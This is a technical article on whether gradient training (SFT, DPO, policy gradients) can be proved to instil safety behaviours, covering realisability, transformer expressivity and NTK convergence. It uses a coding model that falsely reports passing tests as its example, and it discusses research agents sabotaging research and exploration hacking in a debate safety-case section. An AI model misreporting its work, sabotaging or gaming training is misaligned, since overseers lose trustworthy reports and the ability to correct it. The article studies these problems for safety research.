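# Can Gradient Training Be Guaranteed to Instil a Safety Behaviour in a Model?

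## What a training guarantee for a behaviour has to say

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside the network, in the direction that improves a score on some examples. Companies first train AI models this way on huge amounts of text, then train them further to answer honestly, refuse some kinds of request and keep within limits that people set. A behaviour is a property of a model's outputs, and the further training usually improves it. A training guarantee is a stronger claim, a theorem stating that, under listed conditions, a given training procedure ends with a model that has the behaviour. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when learning procedures succeed, has such theorems for simple learners. For a safety behaviour in a large language model, nobody has such a theorem together with evidence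 that the model meets its conditions.

Suppose a coding model writes a program, runs its tests and sends the user a short report. The model should report any test that failed. Anyone with the test log can check the report against it, so the case is easy to state exactly. Falsely reporting success also has an obvious advantage, since a user who sees only the words "all tests passed" will probably rate the work highly.

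### Networks and three ways to train them

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its parameters, a list of numbers that runs to billions in a large language model. The input to a language model is the text so far, and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model writes $y$ after $x$. Training also needs a loss $L(\theta)$, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. Its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and gradient descent repeats the update

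$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Nothing about honesty enters the update except through $L$. Developers start from a base model, the model as it stands before the training stage under discussion, and mostly choose among three procedures.

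Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations. Somebody writes a good response $y$ for each input $x$, and the loss is the average over these examples of

$$-\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the demonstration and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the demonstrated text, token by token. For the coding model the demonstrations would include honest reports from sessions with failed tests. The data contain no dishonest reports, so those lose probability only because the probabilities of all possible reports must sum to one.

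Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs. For each input a rater marks one response, $y_w$, as better than another, $y_l$, and the loss is the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the base model) and $\beta$ is a positive constant that scales the comparison. The loss depends only on how much more the honest report gains, relative to the reference model, than the dishonest one does, and it falls as this difference grows.

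Policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, let the model write its own responses. A reward function $r(x,y)$ scores them; for the coding model it might be a program that compares the report with the test log. The update then climbs the expected reward $J(\theta)$ along

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

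where $D$ is the distribution of inputs. In practice the developer samples a batch of responses, weights the gradient of each by its reward and averages. Responses with higher reward become more probable. A response that never turns up in the samples adds nothing to the average, so the method depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to the wanted responses.

### Three strengths of guarantee

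To prove anything about the coding model's honesty, we must define honesty as a property of the trained function. Let $b(x,y)=0$ when the log in session $x$ shows a failed test and the report $y$ omits or denies it, and $b(x,y)=1$ otherwise. Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model's report on session $x$ scores 0. Two models with the same $q_\theta$ are equally honest by this definition, even if their parameters are quite different, and the definition does not consider why a model reports as it does.

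The weakest useful guarantee holds on average: $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[q_\theta(x)]\le\alpha$. If $D$ covers sessions with failed tests and $\alpha$ is 1%, then 10,000 sessions drawn from $D$ produce at most 100 false reports in expectation. A model can meet this bound by misreporting with 1% probability in every session, or by always misreporting in 1% of sessions, such as those where the failure concerns a security check, and never in the rest.

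A stronger guarantee bounds the share of bad inputs by requiring $q_\theta(x)\le\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$. An average bound implies a guarantee of this kind through Markov's inequality. For example, if the average failure rate is 1%, at most 2% of sessions can have a failure probability above one half. For a model that always gives the same report on the same session, $q_\theta$ is either 0 or 1 and the average is the fraction of bad sessions. The problem is that such a bound does not restrict which inputs make up the fraction $\varepsilon$. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pointed out in its alignment team's May 2025 research agenda that learning theory ordinarily treats these failures as random draws from the data, whereas the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to control where they fall.

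The strongest guarantee is that $q_\theta(x)\le\delta$ for every $x$ in a stated set $X$, regardless of how inputs are distributed. Language models give every token a positive probability, so a model that samples its reports can make $\delta$ tiny but not zero. Testing cannot establish this guarantee for any interesting $X$ because there are too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ inputs of 100 tokens.

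Training is random in its starting parameters and in the examples it uses. A complete guarantee is therefore a statement that, if the network, the data and the procedure meet specified conditions, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ training returns a $\theta$ for which one of the three bounds holds.

### The conditions and how each can fail

Some setting of the parameters $\theta$ has to produce the behaviour, a condition called realisability. If the coding model can read only the last 100,000 tokens of a session and the only trace of a failed test comes earlier, no $\theta$ makes it report correctly in all such sessions.

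The training signal must also distinguish the desired behaviour from the alternatives. Suppose raters see a model's report of its test results but not the test log. They will then give a false "all tests passed" the same rating as a true one. If they also prefer good news, they will rate an honest "one test failed" lower, and a model that always reports success will score better than an honest model. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct this.

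The optimiser also has to reach parameters that produce the wanted behaviour. It can fail to do so even in a toy network with two parameters, $f(x)=abx$. Let the wanted behaviour be $f(x)=x$ and the loss $(ab-1)^2$, so that any $a$ and $b$ with $ab=1$ are a solution. At $a=b=0$ both slopes of the loss are zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. With small enough steps, almost any other starting point leads to a solution, so even here a theorem has to include a condition on where training begins. For real models, the outcome is much less clear. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, the part of the institute's agenda on this topic, notes that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise where others generalise. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a Stanford project based on the premise that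 it is hard to predict which solution training with today's optimisers will reach. The project will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution.

A training guarantee must cover whether good behaviour carries over under distribution shift, when the inputs a model meets in use differ from those it saw in training. Geoffrey Irving, until recently UK AISI's chief scientist, gave 80,000 Hours an example from around 2022. Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions, had become fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still avoided them when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. This is an anecdote about an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers should not rely on that.

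Last, the guarantee must cover whether the behaviour survives later training. If a company trains its coding model to be honest in March and then trains it for speed in June, a guarantee about the March model doesn't cover the June one. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on how fast models forget safety constraints under continued fine-tuning, or on whether an upper limit on that rate can be proved.

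A guarantee about the model in use needs all five conditions, because none makes up for the absence of another. For example, perfectly optimising a signal that cannot detect lies gives no reason to expect honesty. Someone who is 90% confident in each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% confident that all five hold. Some theorems cover two conditions at once. A proof that the behaviour holds for every input in $X$ also covers new inputs in $X$, but it does not show that the behaviour will survive later training.

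A very low training loss shows that some parameters achieve a low loss and that the optimiser found them, but it does not show that the model has learned the behaviour. For example, the honesty of a 200-token SFT demonstration may depend on a single word, "failed". A model that gives this word a probability of only 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 on that token, which adds less than 0.012 to the demonstration's average loss per token. If one demonstration in twenty includes failed tests, this adds about 0.0006 to the overall average, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

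The DPO loss can also fall while the honest report becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the honest report a probability of 0.2 and the false one 0.6, and training changes these to 0.1 and 0.001. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.45, although the honest report is now half as likely. Most of the probability is now on other reports, perhaps ones that do not mention the tests. Even a loss of exactly zero on every training example does not fix what the model does on other inputs. UK AISI writes that infinitely many functions can match the training data "while diverging elsewhere", and the biases of the optimiser, the architecture and the data determine which of them the model learns.

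### Asymptotic guarantees and the debate safety case

UK AISI has been the most explicit about wanting theorems of this kind. Its alignment team calls them asymptotic guarantees, meaning proofs that a process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team worries that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about more capable ones, and that full formal verification may be too hard. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the plan as a middle course: proving that the algorithm has a safety property once training has converged, and then gathering evidence that training did converge.

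Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge (a human, or a model that simulates one) decides who is right. The verdict determines the rewards. The developer then has to defend four claims.

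- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do appreciably better with a different policy.
- In any such equilibrium the system gives wrong answers in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
- Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly larger $\varepsilon$.
- An error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting.

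The claim about equilibrium covers both realisability and what the optimiser can reach. The claim about wrong answers concerns the training signal, and continued training is meant to handle new inputs. The claim about outcomes explains why a guarantee that allows a fraction $\varepsilon$ of failures can be enough. If the agent takes 2,000 actions before its datacentre resets and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is two. If sabotage takes twenty, the margin is comfortable, provided the agent cannot coordinate its errors across resets. If a single bad action is enough and errors are independent, the chance of disaster is about 86%. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the sketch to low-stakes settings and say that it fails elsewhere.

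Their evidence is thinnest for the claim that training reaches the equilibrium, which they split into three parts. First, an efficient pair of debaters that plays the equilibrium must exist, which they expect a proof to show. Second, training must have settled into a local equilibrium, which a developer could support by observing that further training brings diminishing returns. Third, that local equilibrium must be close to a global one. For this third part, they offer only "weak evidence" that SGD could find the global equilibrium in realistic time. The evidence is that fast algorithms exist for a class of games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that. They write that they currently have no good evidence against SGD stopping at a local minimum. They also need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward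 strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They do not know how to get robust assurance of this and call it a major gap.

Existing mathematics is of limited help because learning theory, according to UK AISI, guarantees convergence to a near-optimum "only if everything is convex". A loss is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so every local minimum is also a global one. Even the toy network $f(x)=abx$ has a non-convex loss, since the loss is 0 at $(a,b)=(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at the midpoint. Pfau made the same point about SGD and the models people use today. UK AISI's hopes rest partly on singular learning theory, a branch of learning theory that is closer to real neural networks.

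*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, based on safety engineering: work on alignment safety cases justifies a system after its development, whereas established practice uses a safety case to reduce hazards throughout the system's life. This applies only partly to the debate sketch, because it fixes the deployment setting before training starts and keeps training the agent during deployment. The criticism does apply to anyone who presents a theorem about one finished model as a safety case for everything that later happens to that model.

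Irving and Pfau have since left the institute and, with others, founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that debate and other forms of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help to supervise AI systems, work. Resolution says that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and it does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It intends to prove safety under assumptions about the training process, and to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can, even where they do not strictly hold. Somebody would still have to show how closely a given network's training must match the assumptions for the network to be safe.

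## Whether the network can represent the behaviour

A network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ defines a collection of possible models, one for each setting of $\theta$, which learning theory calls the model class. Training picks one of these models. In the realisable setting, the class contains a model that does the task perfectly. In the agnostic setting it may not, and the learner can at most approach the best model in the class.

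Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, define both settings for models that write text token by token. Call the class $\Pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the source of the demonstrations, for instance the engineers who write honest test reports for the coding model. The setting is realisable if $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi$. The Hellinger distance $D$ between the trained model $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ satisfies

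$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y\Big(\sqrt{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}-\sqrt{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 when the two give every response the same probability and 2 when they never write the same response. Suppose SFT finds the model in a finite class with the lowest loss on $n$ independent demonstrations. In the realisable setting, a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues then gives, with probability at least $1-\kappa$,

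$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\kappa)}{n}.$$

The trained model's rate of false reports exceeds the engineers' rate by at most $D$, however long the reports are. This is a guarantee of the average kind, but it needs an impractical amount of data. A billion 16-bit parameters give a class of $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ models, and reducing $D$ to 0.01 takes about 220 trillion demonstrations. The bound treats every setting of the parameters as a candidate that the data must rule out, and it ignores the fact that training starts from a capable base model. A better guarantee exists for models that train only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Their SFT loss is convex, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that gradient descent finds a good model efficiently, with $D^2$ of order $d/n$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors.

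In the agnostic setting the aim is a bound of the form

$$D^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D^2(\pi,\pi^*)+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n).$$

More data shrinks the last term to zero, but the error of the best model in the class remains, multiplied by a factor $C\ge 1$ that depends on the training method.

Imitation can be agnostic even when the behaviour is realisable. Copying the engineers perfectly requires matching their phrasing and habits, but honesty only requires never hiding a failed test in a report.

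### What universal approximation theorems leave out

People sometimes dismiss the question of realisability on the grounds that neural networks can approximate anything. Yun and colleagues (2020) proved the standard theorem for transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, and *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) summarises it. For any target function from sequences to sequences on a bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance, there is a transformer whose average error over the inputs is below that tolerance. If token order matters, the transformer needs a positional encoding, meaning numbers that mark each token's place.

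The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists at some size. Any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits has a network that computes it, but Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the naive construction grows exponentially with $n$. A network with one unit for each "yes" input may need $2^{99}$ units for 100 bits. Many functions have much smaller networks, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

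Developers fix the size of a model before they know how long its inputs will be, and a fixed size limits what the model can compute even in exact arithmetic. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this by counting. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For transformers of a fixed size, it grows no faster than $n^4$, where $n$ is the input length. Some functions depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in the input. At length 100 there are 96,560,646 possible combinations of counts, and such a function can assign yes or no to each combination independently. The number of combinations grows as $n^5$, so for long enough inputs some of these functions cannot be computed by any transformer of the given size. The proof gives no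 example of such a function, and there is no reason to think that any of them resembles a behaviour somebody wants.

Numerical precision matters more in practice. Computer chips store a number with $p$ binary digits after the leading one and round after every operation. Park and colleagues consider functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Floating-point transformers can represent all of these functions on sequences of up to $6\cdot 2^p-2$ tokens, but from $9\cdot 2^p$ tokens onwards there are some that no transformer can represent, however large it is. The second threshold is 36 tokens for an 8-bit format with $p=2$, 1,152 tokens for the 16-bit format bfloat16 and about 75 million for single precision.

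The cause is rounding in long sums. With $p=2$, the only representable numbers from 8 to just below 16 are 8, 10, 12 and 14. Adding 1 to 8 gives 9, which rounds back to 8, so a running count of failed tests never gets past 8. The proof assumes that the chip adds from left to right and keeps the running sum in the same format. A wider format for sums would raise the limit. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) drops the assumption about order and shows that, with some implementations of the network's nonlinear step, there are still functions the network cannot represent.

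The textbook conclusion that a suitable positional encoding makes transformers more expressive assumes exact arithmetic. With floating-point rounding, the usual additive encoding can lose information, because adding any nonzero number makes some different inputs identical. Park and colleagues avoid this by storing the position in a separate coordinate.

An existence theorem also does not provide a way to find the parameters. Its proof constructs them from full knowledge of the target, whereas gradient descent uses only examples.

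### Parity and the details of the architecture

Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Theorists like it because flipping any bit changes the answer. It also shows how much a claim about what transformers can represent depends on the kind of transformer.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every input length. In a single layer, the last position takes a weighted average over the input, and each bit adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator and the denominator. The answer therefore depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, with a fixed maximum degree. Kane proved in 2014 that, on average over inputs and up to logarithmic factors, at most about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ possible single-bit flips change such an answer, whereas all $n$ change parity. One layer can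 compute a majority vote, and with 101 bits, only about 8 of the 101 possible flips change that result on average.

They also construct a four-layer transformer that does compute parity. It counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is even. When ones make up only a small share of the input, three layers are enough. The first computes an average that encodes the number of ones, $\Sigma$, and the second turns this average into a number large enough to focus attention sharply. The third puts nearly all its attention on position $\Sigma$ and reads off $+1$ if that position is even and $-1$ if it is odd. To handle other inputs, an extra layer before these three splits the input into interleaved parts that each have few ones, and the last layer combines the parities of the parts.

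The table lists this construction alongside earlier results that Kozachinskiy and colleagues review. Full attention lets every token draw on the whole input, whereas causal attention, which models that write text generally use, limits each token to itself and earlier tokens.

| Attention | Positional encoding | Masking | Layers | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head attends to exactly one token | Any | Full | Any fixed number | Impossible |
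| Softmax (a weighted average) | Any | Either | 1 | Impossible |
| Softmax | Position divided by input length | Full | 2 | Possible |
| Softmax | Independent of input length, no bound on its growth | Full | 3 | Possible |
| Softmax | Independent of input length, grows polynomially | Either | 4 | Possible |

Even the last construction is very different from a normal language model. Its positional encoding includes the tenth power of the position, which is $10^{30}$ at position 1,000, while the largest number in the 16-bit half-precision format is 65,504. Such results also depend on the network's width and numerical precision, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), and they apply only to a single pass through the network. A transformer that can write enough intermediate steps before answering can simulate any computation, so a limit on immediate answers may not apply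 to a model that reasons in writing.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, examined how well seven theories predict the performance of small trained transformers on 19 tasks. The two most permissive theories class 17 of the tasks as easy, and their predictions were correct on only 10 of the 19. Impossibility results were more accurate, but they also failed where the theory had simplified too much. For example, theories in which each head attends to a single token imply that transformers cannot compute majority, yet trained transformers learned it and generalised to inputs eight times as long as those in training. On parity, transformers failed to fit even their training data, which suggests that the optimiser caused the failure.

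### Imitation when no model in the class fits

When no model in the class copies the demonstrators perfectly, SFT can select a much worse model than the best one available. Suppose the class has only two models, and the demonstrators are engineers who always write the same response to a given session. In 99.9% of sessions they write an ordinary honest report, and in the other 0.1% they write an unusual response of 200 tokens. Model A copies the ordinary reports perfectly but gives each token of the unusual responses a probability of 1/50,000. Model B copies the unusual responses perfectly, but in ordinary sessions it writes the honest report half the time and a false one the other half.

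Model A's average loss per session is $0.001\times 200\times\ln 50{,}000\approx 2.2$, and model B's is $0.999\times\ln 2\approx 0.69$. SFT therefore favours B, which misreports in about half of all sessions, over A, which is right in 99.9% of them. These are averages over unlimited data, so collecting more demonstrations would not change this result. Because of the logarithm, an improbable response has a very large loss, which grows with the length of the response.

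Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best model in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrators, next-token prediction on responses of $H$ tokens can return a model at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2H$, up to a constant ceiling. Any other method that minimises a separate loss for each token still has a factor $C$ proportional to $H$ in the worst case. An estimator that compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole responses keeps $C$ constant, but it is impractical for general model classes because it has to solve a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. Even for linear models on fixed features, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can make $C$ grow much more slowly than a power of $H$.

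The lower bound for token-by-token losses comes from an artificial example in which the best model's error is only $2^{-H}$ and the class shares no parameters between token positions, whereas a language model uses the same parameters at every position. So the result doesn't show that SFT on a real model loses a factor of $H$, but a proof about SFT still needs either realisability or some other condition that excludes cases like models A and B.

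### DPO and rewards that the model cannot express

DPO instead needs the raters' reward function to be realisable. In its loss, the term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each response acts as the model's implicit reward for that response. Suppose raters follow a hidden true reward $r^*$ and prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))$. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward the model class can express whose predicted preferences are closest to the raters' preferences, with each kind of pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the model class can express $r^*$, DPO recovers it. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so the model class typically can't express $r^*$, and the result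 then depends on which pairs the developer collected.

A model with one parameter can show the problem. Suppose the coding model has three possible responses to one prompt: $a$, which doesn't mention the tests, $b$, which reports the failed test, and $c$, which claims that everything passed. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model gives them logits $\theta$, $0$ and $-\theta$, so their probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $1$ and $e^{-\theta}$. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each has probability one third. No value of $\theta$ makes the honest report $b$ the most probable, because $a$ is more probable than $b$ when $\theta$ is positive, and $c$ is more probable than $b$ when $\theta$ is negative.

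Suppose every pair in the data compares $b$ with $a$, and raters prefer $b$ with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. The model's implicit reward for $b$ exceeds that for $a$ by $-\beta\theta$, so DPO matches the raters exactly at $\theta=-1/\beta$. But lowering $\theta$ also raises the logit of the false report $c$, which never appears in the data. The probability of $c$ ends up at 67% with $\beta=1$ and above 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$.

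Adding other pairs changes the answer, as these calculations with $\beta=1$ show.

| Training | $\theta$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compare $a$ and $b$ | −1.00 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.58 |
| DPO, 90% compare $a$ and $b$, 5% each of the others | −0.60 | 16% | 30% | 54% | 0.76 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.43 | 48% | 31% | 21% | 1.11 |
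| Highest mean reward in the class | 1.01 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.15 |

If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, $c$ ranks first once comparisons of $a$ with $b$ make up more than about 65% of the data. Every rater in this example follows the true reward, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum.

DPO can fail even when the class, unlike this one, can favour the best response. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have logits $\theta$, $-\theta$ and $0$ and rewards 2, 3 and 1, so any negative $\theta$ makes the best response the most probable. The base model gives each response a probability of one third, so coverage is not the problem. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$. The best response then loses probability, the second-best becomes the most probable and the mean reward drops below its starting value. If most pairs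 compare the two best responses, DPO lowers $\theta$ and favours the best response. DPO can fail here because it needs the true reward to be realisable, and this class can realise the behaviour but not the reward.

Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response during training. It restricts these numbers to directions that make no difference, near the base model, to what reinforcement learning on the true reward would do. In the coding example, this means $a$ and $c$ must have the same $\delta$, while $b$ can have any value. The extra number for $b$ absorbs the part of its reward that the model can't express. As long as the data include some pairs of each kind, in any proportions, AuxDPO gives $\theta=0.5$ at $\beta=1$. The probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%, and the mean reward is 1.12. The false report is no longer the most likely response,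 but neither is the honest report, because no training method can produce a model outside the class.

The theorem for AuxDPO assumes unlimited data and a large $\beta$, which keeps the trained model close to the base model. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a finite-data version on three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These gains fit the theory, but they do not by themselves show that misspecification limited DPO's performance.

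### Whether safety behaviours are realisable

None of these results settles whether a particular safety behaviour is realisable in a particular large language model. Some behaviours are trivially realisable. For example, it is easy to construct parameters that make a model give the same refusal to every request, including the harmful ones. The interesting question is whether a single $\theta$ can make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer all others usefully.

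A developer can show that a behaviour is realisable on a finite list of inputs by producing one model that gets them all right. Extending this to every input in a large set $X$ takes a proof about that model. Showing that a behaviour is not realisable takes an impossibility theorem, which requires a mathematical definition of the behaviour or of a task it contains. Such a definition is feasible for the coding model, which has to detect whether any entry in the log is a failure in order to report honestly that something failed. Under all seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared, the bare version of this task, finding a given symbol in a string, is easy. Small transformers learned it, and at least one of five pretrained language models solved it for 128 symbols without writing intermediate reasoning. These results make realisability plausible but don't prove it, because real logs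 are messier than strings of symbols. "Refuse harmful requests" has no comparable definition, so it isn't clear what an impossibility theorem about it would state.

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a network cannot represent a behaviour. With reasoning switched off, none of the five pretrained models reliably solved the majority task on 128-bit inputs, though much smaller transformers learn it when trained on it.

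## When gradient descent is proved to fit its training data

Even if some setting of the parameters produces the behaviour, gradient descent may not find it, because a neural network's loss is not convex. A series of theorems starting around 2018 addresses this problem by tracking the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its parameters. In a wide enough network, these outputs follow a simple linear equation.

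### Squared loss in a very wide network

Take a network with a single number as output, $n$ training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, and the squared loss $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Let gradient descent take infinitely small steps, so that $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L(\theta)$, and write $e_i=f_\theta(x_i)-y_i$ for the error on example $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{de_i}{dt}=\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_j K_{ij}\,e_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\nabla f_\theta(x_i)\cdot\nabla f_\theta(x_j).$$

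The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Its entry for two inputs is large when a change of parameters that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. If $K$ stays constant during training, the solution is $e(t)=\exp(-Kt)\,e(0)$. The error along each eigenvector of $K$ then shrinks at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, and with $\lambda$ for the smallest eigenvalue,

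$$L(t)\le e^{-2\lambda t}L(0).$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss falls a hundredfold within $\ln(100)/0.2\approx 23$ units of time. Gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ takes at most about $23/\eta$ steps to do the same.

Suppose we reduce the coding model to a classifier that should output $+1$ if a session log contains a failed test and $-1$ if it doesn't. Two logs differ in a single line, and $K$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, which gives eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. Both outputs start at 0. If the two logs should get the same answer, the error lies along the fast eigenvector and the loss falls a hundredfold in 1.2 units of time. If the line that differs is a failed test, the logs should get opposite answers, so the error lies along the slow eigenvector and the same fall takes the full 23. If the logs are identical but have different labels, all four entries of $K$ are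 1 and $\lambda$ is zero. The network must give both logs the same output, so the loss starts at 1 and stays there.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) turns this calculation into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only the first layer is trained, starting from random weights. If no two inputs are parallel, the infinitely wide version of the network has $\lambda>0$. A width $m$ of order $n^6/(\lambda^4\kappa^3)$ is then enough for the loss to fall at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, with probability at least $1-\kappa$. The exponent is half that of the simple calculation because $K$ changes slightly during training, and the proof guarantees only that its smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda/2$. For $n=1{,}000$ examples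 and $\lambda=0.1$, the factor $n^6/\lambda^4$ alone is $10^{22}$. Du and colleagues deliberately used simple probability bounds and expect that better ones would reduce the required width.

The theorem's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded. The network will therefore fit the training set whether failed runs are labelled correctly or all marked "all passed".

### Why width keeps the kernel constant, and what this costs

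The toy network $f(x)=abx$, trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, has $K=a^2+b^2$. At $a=b=0$ the kernel is zero, which is another way to see why gradient descent cannot leave that point. Now add up $m$ copies:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_rb_r\,x.$$

If half the copies start at $a_r=b_r=1$ and the other half at $a_r=1$, $b_r=-1$, the output is initially 0 and $K=2$. Solving the equations of gradient descent exactly gives $K=2\sqrt{1+1/m}$ when the output reaches 1. With two copies, $K$ has by then risen by 22% and some weights have moved by 39%. With 10,000 copies, $K$ has risen by 0.005% and each weight has moved by about 0.5%. The output can still change by 1 because thousands of small weight changes all push it in the same direction.

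In the ReLU network, a hidden unit changes its contribution to the kernel $K$ only when it switches on or off for some input. Few random units start close to a switching point, so small weight changes switch few of them. While $K$ stays nearly constant, the errors shrink exponentially, and because they shrink this fast, the weights move too little to change $K$ much. Both hold throughout training if the network is wide enough. For deeper fully connected networks, Jacot and colleagues proved that $K$ is constant during training in the limit of infinite width.

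A network with a constant $K$ is a linear model. Its features, the entries of $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$, depend on the random starting parameters $\theta_0$, and training only learns how to weight them. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. They show that a model doesn't have to be wide to train this way, since multiplying its output by a large constant has the same effect if the initial output is near zero. When they made practical image networks train this way, performance dropped and was no better than that of some classical linear methods.

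Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable at infinite width. They considered a broad family of rules for scaling starting weights and step sizes with width. Under any stable rule in this family that changes the network's function at all, the infinite-width network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves the last layer's features essentially as random as they began. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as vectors. The kernel version placed US cities and states at random, while wide networks that learn features separated the two groups.

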